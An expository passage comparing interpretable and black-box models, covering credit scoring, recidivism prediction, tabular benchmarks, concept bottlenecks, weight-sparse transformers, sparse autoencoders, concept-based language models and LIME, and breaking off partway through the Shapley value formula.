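If chance reverses a fraction ρ of outcomes, the difference between any two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a network has an error of 2% and a scorecard has an error of 7%, a difference of five points. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their errors become 30.8% and 32.8%, a difference of two points. A rule that accepts the scorecard if its error is within three points of the network's would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second.

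Noise also has an indirect effect, according to Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*. Flexible models overfit more when outcomes are noisy, so analysts who compare models on held-out data tend to move to a simpler class. Good models make up a larger share of that simpler class.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) explains why a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In the easiest version of the argument, simple models are scattered through the larger class as if drawn at random. If a share r of all models belongs to the Rashomon set and there are K simple models, the chance that at least one of them belongs to it is 1 − (1 − r)^K. A bank with 20 yes/no conditions can choose six of them for a scorecard in 38,760 ways, even before it assigns any points. If only one model in 10,000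 belonged to the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of these scorecards did would still be about 98%.

The argument can fail because simple models are not really random draws. In the currency example, no sum of separate inputs comes within twenty percentage points of the best rule, however many cards the bank tries. A more careful version of the argument assumes that every flexible model has a simple one close to it, and that the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain that simple model. These assumptions are plausible if risk rises or falls fairly steadily with each input, but the bank cannot know in advance whether they hold. It still has to find the simple model and decide what margin it can accept, given that one percentage point is 1,000 decisions in every 100,000.

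Models in the Rashomon set are about equally accurate but can treat individuals very differently. Two models that are each wrong about 15% of borrowers can disagree on up to 30% of them. A bank's choice among these models therefore affects who gets a loan, and the bank can look for one that is easier to read or treats groups more equally.

### Short rules for predicting arrest

Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is a noisy problem of this kind. The rule list that roughly matched COMPAS in Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

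Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, also tested a complex model learned from data, which COMPAS is not. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 45% were arrested again within two years, so always predicting "no" would have been correct for 55% of them. COMPAS was correct for about 65%. A weighted sum of only age and number of previous convictions was correct for about 67%, and a flexible nonlinear model with seven inputs did no better, at about 65%.

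These results fit the Rashomon argument well, but they come from one county and a few recorded facts per person. A flexible model can exploit interactions only among recorded inputs. Models with equal overall accuracy can also differ in how their errors are distributed across groups, which was the subject of a separate dispute about COMPAS.

### Reviews of many data sets

Broader comparisons also found small differences. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model with cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This contradicts the chart on which accuracy always falls as explainability rises, but interpretable models may still be less accurate on some data sets.

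*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same real data, 430 data sets in total. Nearly half of the papers came from environmental and agricultural science. The papers' authors declared the neural network better on 27% of the data sets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the remaining 46%, often because they were mainly interested in a third model.

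Such verdicts don't show how large a difference is, so Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported scores. For each data set, they took the logarithm of the GAM's error divided by the network's error, which is positive when the network is better and zero when the two are equal. The values scattered widely around zero, and neither kind of model was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more inputs, but this advantage narrowed over the years.

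The data sets in this review were typically small, with a median of 1,400 records and seven inputs. Where the papers gave the number of hidden layers, the network had only one for 70% of data sets. Only 35% of data sets came with enough detail to calculate the network's size, and the median was 21 adjustable numbers, not counting the input layer. The bank's network from the first section has over 10,000, counted the same way. A shallow network with few records and few inputs can make little use of its flexibility, so the review supports only weak conclusions about the best black boxes, though it is good evidence of how scientists have used neural networks. It also left out preprints, and its search ended in November 2024.

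### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of black box, have since overtaken the older ones. Each is a large neural network that its developers train once, usually on a vast number of artificial tables. To make each table, a program creates a network of causes and effects and generates data from it. The program then hides some of the outcomes, and the model learns to predict them. After enough training, the model can predict missing outcomes in new tables. The bank gives it 80,000 past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application, and the model returns a default probability without further training.

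This makes the model opaque in a new way. The bank no longer has weights that describe its own borrowers, because the weights are the same for every task and the bank's records are part of the input. One leading model, TabPFN-3.5, has 220 million weights and accepts up to a million records, according to *TabPFN-3.5*, the technical report from its maker, Prior Labs (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *TabAbax* that mislabeled records in the input can worsen such a model's predictions without any visible sign.

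*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) set up the main public comparison, a continually updated leaderboard. It kept 51 of the 1,053 data sets it reviewed from earlier benchmarks, discarding duplicates, artificial data, disguised image tasks and anything else that did not reflect a real prediction problem on a table. The task is to predict a category in 38 of them and a number in 13. Most methods ran with their default settings and with 200 random settings. The EBM had a fair chance, since its developers supplied the range of settings. A few of its runs exceeded the one-hour time limit that applied to every method.

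The leaderboard ranks methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess. On each data set, every method plays every other, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings are set so that, if one method is d points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

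The second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if one switched to the best method for that data set:

improvability = (method's error − lowest error) / method's error × 100%

For a yes/no outcome, the error is 1 − AUC. The leaderboard averages the result over all data sets. Cheng and colleagues give a version from October 2026 with 99 entries. These are some of them, with the chance of beating the EBM that the ratings imply:

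| Method | Elo | Improvability | Implied chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% | 97% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% | 70% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 39% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

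The foundation models ran with their default settings. For the others, the table gives the best version, which averages the predictions of several fitted models. Reading several EBMs at once is impractical, so the EBM with default settings is a fairer guide to how well a readable model performs, although even that entry averages eight fits. It scores 1,192 and 22.2%, only slightly worse than the EBM in the table.

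On average, the EBM outperforms the random forest, Breiman's example of an accurate but unreadable model. It does moderately worse than boosted trees, the usual choice of the past decade, and the gap is much larger for predicting numbers than categories. Based on the ratings, CatBoost has a 64% chance of beating the EBM at predicting a category and an 89% chance at predicting a number.

The EBM is clearly less accurate than the foundation models on average, and the gap has grown because the best methods have improved, although the EBM has not got worse. Its improvability was 14.4% when the leaderboard started in 2025 and 20.6% by October 2026. The new models also outperform the older black boxes by more than before, with CatBoost's improvability rising from 7.6% to 16.7% over the same period.

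Several TabArena developers now work for Prior Labs, whose models they help to rank, and Cheng and colleagues were presenting their own model. But the two highest-rated models come from neither group, and the lead over the EBM is far too large to be explained by small choices in the set-up.

### How large the gaps really are

An Elo rating is based on how often a model wins, not on the size of its wins. A model that beat another by 0.001 AUC on every data set would be rated hundreds of points higher, although no customer or loan officer would notice the difference.

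Improvability accounts for the size of the gap between methods, but it can also exaggerate that gap. On a data set about airline customers' satisfaction, the EBM had an AUC of 0.986 and the best single method 0.995. Both are excellent, but the error (1 − AUC) falls from 0.014 to 0.005, an improvability of 64%. Jäger and colleagues found the same effect when they compared their model with a rival, as most of the gap in improvability came from two data sets on which the AUC was already above 0.997.

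Results on single data sets are therefore more informative than either average. Erickson and colleagues published them for the methods available in 2025. The table gives the AUC on five data sets about credit and health and one about whether drivers accept a coupon:

| Data set | Linear model | EBM | Best single method | Fall in error from EBM to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit, 150,000 records | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
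| Home equity credit, 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Credit card default, 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% |
| German credit, 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 4% |
| Hospital records of diabetics, 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 2% |
| Coupons for drivers, 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |

On the four credit data sets, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) came within 0.01 of the best method. The linear model was further from the best method than the EBM on all six data sets. A bank that replaces a linear model with an EBM therefore gets most of the available improvement in accuracy on the three larger credit data sets and keeps a model people can read.

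The largest losses were on physical measurements. In predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, the EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels, against 1.07 for the best method. In predicting diamond prices, the typical errors were $612 for the EBM and $510 for the best method. This fits the argument about noise in the data, because the shape of a wing and the speed of the air almost determine the sound it makes, while a loan application leaves out most of what will happen to the borrower. There are exceptions in both directions. The EBM did badly on the coupon data, even though drivers' choices are also noisy, and it had the lowest error of any single method in predicting people's medical insurance costs.

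These figures are from before the strongest foundation models, which may have widened the gaps on the credit data too.

### What is left of the claim that there is no trade-off

Rudin denied only that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. This still holds, since in 2025 an EBM did as well as any other model on some of the 51 data sets. The broader claim, that a careful analyst will usually find a readable model as accurate as the best black box on tabular data, is now much harder to defend, because the evidence for it predates the models that now lead the table. The recidivism comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, the study by Kruschel and colleagues first appeared in 2024, and Doohan and colleagues ended their search that year.

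The leaderboard could overstate the loss for two reasons. First, it tests every method on the data as they are, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that work on the inputs could improve the predictions and change the ranking. In Rudin's experience with the New York electrical grid, readable models helped the team do that work. Second, the leaderboard excludes data where the future may differ from the past, as in lending, where a bank learns from old loans and applies the result to new ones.

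The foundation models have a smaller lead on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 data sets, including some that test a model on later cases or on groups it has not seen. Cheng and colleagues report ratings that give Kumo-Tabular an 83% chance of beating LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, on BeyondArena, compared with 96% on TabArena. According to Jäger and colleagues, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on data split by time or by group and on very large data sets. Linear models do badly under these conditions, but BeyondArena's published table includes no EBM, so it doesn't show how the best additive models do.

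Neither leaderboard includes a points-based scorecard or a short rule list, so they do not measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by requiring a model that fits on one page. The EBM's result measures the accuracy lost by using a readable model of moderate length.

### Training time

Readable models differ in how much computing they need, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) needs little. In the 2025 results, an EBM with default settings took about five seconds to train per 1,000 records, compared with about seven for CatBoost, and made predictions at least as quickly.

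In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues found that methods which search explicitly for a sparse structure, such as the best possible small tree, take considerably longer to train than other interpretable models. They compared interpretable models only with one another, so the result does not show how training times compare with those of black-box models. The sparse methods are slow because there are so many possible structures to search. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 970,200 ways to choose and order three of them, and about nine billion ways to choose and order five. Algorithms can rule out most of these without trying them, but the number still grows quickly. The extra time is needed only when the model is trained, so it matters most to an organisation that retrains often or has many inputs.

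### When the remaining gap matters

The value of a higher AUC depends on the decisions made with the model. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans, 10,000 of them would default, and the bank refuses the 20,000 with the highest risk scores. Suppose too that the scores of defaulters and of other applicants follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.865, the bank refuses about 6,925 of the defaulters. With an AUC of 0.867, it refuses about 40 more defaulters and lends to about 40 more applicants who would repay. If the AUC rose from 0.807 to 0.852, as it did for the coupons, the bank would refuse about 800 more defaulters.

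Being able to explain each refusal and find mistakes like the asthma rule may be worth 40 extra defaults to the bank, but probably not 800. The 800 reliable applicants who would otherwise be refused would also benefit from the better model. In a hospital, where each error might be a missed case of a fatal disease, avoiding even 40 errors could justify a black box, provided that the measured improvement is real. The pneumonia network also had the better AUC, but its predictions could have been deadly for patients with asthma.

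A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model with a few days' work. It can train an EBM and the best available black box on its older loans, test both on its most recent ones, and check how many decisions differ and for whom. If the difference in accuracy is within the normal variation between test samples, the bank has no reason to prefer the black box. If the difference is large, the EBM is still useful, because the bank can examine the cases on which the two models disagree to look for an interaction to add to the EBM or an error in its data.

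## How much performance interpretability costs in language and image models

Each column of a loan record means something by itself, but images and text have no equivalent. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and moving a bird slightly to the left changes almost all of them, although the bird is the same. A points card that added two points when pixel 40,217 was bright would be neither useful for prediction nor understandable. Single words carry more meaning than single pixels, but they still depend on context, since "not" can reverse a sentence and "bank" can mean the side of a river.

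Neural networks deal with this by computing features from many pixels or words at once, but people often have no name for these features. A readable model of images or text therefore needs learned features that people can understand. How much accuracy the model loses depends largely on how much of the network has to be readable.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, reaches its decision in two steps:

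photograph → scores for named concepts → decision

A neural network first scores each bird photograph on a list of concepts such as "red breast" and "hooked beak". A second model, usually a weighted sum, then picks the species from these scores alone. In the original version, people label the concepts in the training photographs, and training penalises errors in both the concepts and the species. A birdwatcher can check which concepts led to an answer, correct a wrong score and see whether the answer changes. The first step is still a black box, because nobody can see how the network recognised a hooked beak.

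The bottleneck loses accuracy when the list leaves out a concept that matters. If two equally common species differ only in eye colour and the list omits it, both species get the same scores, so the second model can be right about only half of these birds, however much data it has. An unrestricted network could use eye colour to tell them apart. This is approximation error again, caused by a missing concept instead of a missing interaction.

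*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured the performance loss on two collections of photographs, ImageNet100 (100 kinds of object) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). A language model wrote the lists of concepts, and a second network, trained to match images with text, supplied the target scores, so nobody had to label concepts by hand. The comparison model was a simple classifier that used the same image features without a bottleneck.

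| Model | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | 47.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 82.3% | 33.6% |
| Bottleneck trained to imitate the model without one | 85.5% | 35.4% |

The loss shrank when the researchers used better components. On ImageNet100, using a different image-and-text network to score the concepts raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 90.1%, 1.2 percentage points below the model without a bottleneck. With the strongest image features they tried, accuracy was 96.1% with the bottleneck and 96.6% without it. Much of the nine-point loss in the table therefore came from poor concept scores and the training method rather than the bottleneck itself. However, a small loss is useful only if the model actually uses the concepts.

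### When information leaks past the concepts

A concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. A score labelled "hooked beak" might be slightly higher in photographs taken at sea, and the second model could use this to recognise seabirds. Leakage also matters for bias, because a score labelled "swelling" in a medical model could carry information about the patient's sex, and a doctor who read the list of concepts would not notice.

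In many recent models, leakage follows directly from the arithmetic. Let f(x) be the features that the network computes from photograph x. If a matrix W_c turns these features into concept scores and a matrix W_f turns the scores into a decision, the output is

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c

The two steps are equivalent to one weighted sum of the original features. If the list of concepts is long enough, these weights can take any values, so the model can be as accurate as one without a bottleneck, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. Both models still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 images correctly.

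Adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores prevents this collapse. With that step in place, swapping in irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, which shows that the concept names now mattered. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so even meaningless scores contained a good deal of information about the photographs that the second model could use. Tapli and colleagues recommend this swap as a standard test and acknowledge that their own most accurate models still need checking for leakage.

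The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that add an unnamed channel beside the concepts to recover lost accuracy. These models are trained to keep concept-related information out of that channel. A hybrid can therefore use information that the concepts leave out, such as the missing eye colour. However, part of each decision now depends on numbers that nobody can interpret, so readers can learn little from a hybrid's accuracy unless its developers also report how much it relies on the unnamed channel.

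### Prototypes and the case for readable vision models

Prototype networks compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and add up the similarities to choose a class, so they don't need a list of concepts. A prototype network might identify a sparrow because its head resembles the head in one training photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another. ProtoPNet, the best-known version, replaces each learned prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph so that a person can look at it. But the network measures similarity in its own internal features, so a person can see which patches it matched but can't always tell whether colour, shape or background made them match.

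Rudin's group developed ProtoPNet, their main evidence that interpretable vision models need not lose accuracy. In 2019 they tested it on photographs of 200 bird species and of car models. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of the same networks without prototypes, and several prototype networks combined did about as well as some of the best models of the time. Rudin later acknowledged that neural networks dominate vision, which is compatible with the claim about interpretable models because a prototype network is a neural network with a readable final stage.

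Later results support the claim on narrow tasks. The best bottleneck model of Tapli and colleagues reached 86.7% on the same birds, and the near-tie on ImageNet100 also supports the claim. Their Places365 results do not, because the bottleneck lost about twelve points even after imitating the unrestricted model. Birds and cars have distinctive parts that people already use to tell them apart, which suits both concepts and prototypes. Recognizing a scene such as an office or a waiting room may depend more on the overall arrangement.

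### Transformers with few connections

Concept bottlenecks and prototypes make the last stage of a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole network readable by removing most of its connections. They worked with transformers, the networks behind most large language models. A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of text. At each position in the text, it holds a list of numbers, called channels. Its layers read from these channels and write results back. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other layers combine the information at a single position.

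In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. Training can spread one concept across many channels and use one neuron for several concepts, as in superposition. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses connections the model needs elsewhere, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

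Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually removed connections during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also allowed only about one in four neurons and channels to be active at once.

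To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them.

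The search switches off as many nodes as possible, freezing each at its average value so that it no longer responds to the text. It stops when the remaining circuit just reaches a fixed level of performance, typically a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Performance on the task collapsed when the researchers froze only the circuit and left everything else running, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

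### Reading a circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. An early layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it records where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention layer finds the position with the first signal and copies the second signal from it. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

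A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, is better evidence that the researchers understood the model, because it let them predict mistakes. The model estimates whether a list is inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did, even with the rest of the model running. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, two closing brackets where one was correct.

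Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Interpreting the readable model thus exposed a fault in dense models that nobody had interpreted, much as the readable rules about asthma raised suspicions about the pneumonia network.

These examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for looking simple. They spent about a day interpreting each by hand, and only partly understood the third, which tracks a variable's type. In the harder tasks, many nodes also had other functions. The main measure of interpretability was the number of edges in a circuit, which doesn't show whether a person can understand it. A model can also be large even if its circuit for one task is small.

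### The price of sparse connections

Removing more connections from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because it had more ways to arrange its connections. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered irregularly through a block save them almost no work. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers think that such models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will be able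 to train a leading model this way.

The main drawback here is therefore the extra computing required. With 100 times as much computing, a developer might get a small readable model that predicts as well as a dense one, but on a fixed computing budget the readable model would be far less capable. Sparse attention requires less computing. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have retrained existing language models so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens, and performance stayed close to the original. This makes it easier to see where information moves, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

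### Sparse models in 2026

Gao and colleagues explained circuits for tasks they had chosen in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked how many individual weights can be explained. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Removing one weight, for example, changed predictions near words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

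They then tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else repaired no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded trivial rules such as "always".

On this test, about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable explanation, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Pythia learned from different text, so they also made a fairer comparison between two models with the same design and training stories. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining nonzero weights still lack a short, reliable explanation.

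*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extended weight-sparse training from Python to predicting steps in computer-checked proofs. Its models had about 416 million weights, and training set between none and 90% of them to zero. The sparsest kept about 42 million, or one in 10, a much milder restriction than keeping one in 1,000. The study treats the degree of sparsity as one factor that can change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

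Researchers can also restrict how many neurons are active instead of how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight may be active at any position. To test whether the neurons were understandable, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use only that description to predict which new passages would activate it. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

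The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to predict that well, an eighth as many. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M measures how wide the layers are, and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. If this held for large models, making neurons readable would sacrifice fairly little performance. However, the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and children's stories are unusually simple text.

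### Studying a dense model afterwards

Researchers can also leave the dense model as it is and look for readable features inside it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the first one's internal numbers. Let x be the list of numbers that the dense model holds at some position in the text. The autoencoder computes an approximation of it, x̂:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

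The matrix W_enc turns x into a much longer list, with one entry for each of perhaps thousands or millions of possible features. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed pattern for each remaining feature. The two b terms are constants, and training adjusts them and both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and researchers label it by reading the passages in which it is most active.

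The dense model loses no accuracy, because its users still run the original. However, the labelled features describe x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, which leaves out part of x. One way to measure what is missing is to run the model on x̂ instead. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing. The features therefore missed a good deal of what GPT-4 had gained from the additional computing.

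A close approximation may still consist of the wrong features. Nobody can check this in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which features it uses. Korznikov and colleagues could check it in their sparse model, because each layer's output is by design a sum of eight known patterns, one for each active neuron. They trained an autoencoder on one layer, with the right number of features and the right K, and it reproduced the output with an error of only 3.8%.

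They then compared each neuron's true pattern with the most similar pattern in the autoencoder, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.465. The best match among 8,192 random patterns would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder did better than chance, but it did not recover most of the patterns accurately. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, scored 0.709.

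Errors of this kind carry over into explanations of behaviour. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier study, which built circuits from autoencoder features, needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. Their own string circuit has 12 nodes, although it comes from a far less capable model. A developer who studies a dense model after training it keeps its accuracy but gets an incomplete explanation.

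### Language models built around concepts

Two language models of 2026 build the readable features in during training, at much lower cost than weight sparsity. The larger is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Its developer, the company Guide Labs, describes it in a paper by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a concept bottleneck with both an unnamed channel and a remainder. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal numbers h into three parts:

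h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the company extracted from millions of documents. The model also learns, without labels, about three times as many unknown concepts. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time. The score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of h, so it divides exactly into one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

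On average, concepts account for 88% of the total size of these contributions. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person can put into words. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, which would have made the figure 100%, but the model's abilities fell too much without it, so they kept it.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six ordinary open models of similar size had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. These models used between two and sixteen times as much computing for training, so the gap of about six points overstates how much the concepts reduce performance. But Steerling-8B fell well behind the four stronger models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 46.4% while they scored between 64% and 66%.

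For a direct comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the concepts. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with the size of the model. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the library of concepts made up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. As the researchers acknowledge, this puts the small readable models at a disadvantage and makes the performance loss appear to shrink faster with size than it does. They did not compare Steerling-8B with an identical model without concepts, and Steerling-8B predicted text slightly worse than they expected from the results of their small models.

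The smaller model, PRISM, has a cleaner test. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a project of Harvard University and Guide Labs, describes how PRISM adapts prototypes to text. The model has 16,384 prototypes, each of which represents a recurring pattern in the training text and makes certain next words more likely. After "The Riverwalk in San", for instance, one prototype favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". At most 32 prototypes are active for each word, and as in Steerling-8B, a remainder carries whatever they don't capture.

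For comparison, Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same design on the same text. Each model learned from ten billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word (lower is better).

| Parameters and training text | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
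| 124 million, FineWeb | 44.2% | 42.9% | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 46.2% | 44.9% | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| 760 million, FineWeb | 47.4% | 45.2% | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 48.9% | 49.0% | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 49.7% | 47.3% | 15.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy figures understate the drop in performance, because models of this size do little better than guessing on some of the tests. Perplexity was worse with prototypes in every comparison. The drop also varied with the training text. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 40 to 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion, while on FineWeb a second pass through the same 10 billion tokens was more than enough.

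Features that a model learns with its prototypes seem more useful than features researchers extract later. Ley and colleagues froze one of their models and learned small corrections to its answers based on which prototypes were active. This raised accuracy on four tests by an average of 2.7 points. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model raised it by 0.3 points.

Steerling-8B and PRISM both derive their concepts or prototypes from the internal numbers of a large transformer that nobody can interpret. If a bank used such a model to assess letters from borrowers, a loan officer could see that the concept "financial hardship" had counted against an applicant, but not why the model had found hardship in her letter. These designs need little extra computing because they leave the transformer uninterpreted. PRISM's prototypes add 1.7% to the parameters of its largest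 model and slow training by less than 3%, while Gao and colleagues, who tried to make every step interpretable, needed at least 100 times as much computing.

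## Explaining a black box after training

A bank can use a second method to explain its neural network's decisions afterwards, without losing any of the network's accuracy. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one case, Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Each leaves out part of what the network does, sometimes the part a developer or an applicant most needs to know.

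### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on complicated functions often looking simple close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it only has to run the model. To explain a refusal, LIME makes thousands of copies of the application, changes some inputs at random, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the network's outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the real application. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

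If x is the application, f the network and z an altered copy, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the application, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many inputs g may use.

The choice of σ can change the explanation completely. Suppose the network has learned the earlier dollar and euro pattern, so it predicts default with probability 0.9 if a borrower's income and loan are in different currencies and 0.1 if they match. An applicant earns dollars and wants a loan in euros, and LIME tries all four combinations once. If each changed input cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, LIME gives her income and her loan a coefficient of 0.65 each. If each change only halves the weight, the coefficients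 are 0.27, and if all copies count equally, they are zero. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple model fits the altered copies. That would give some warning here, since with halved weights the simple model accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the network's predictions.

LIME generates the altered copies at random, so running it again can also change the coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that arises when LIME fits its simple model.

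### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed the best-known version, SHAP. The contribution of input i is

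φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

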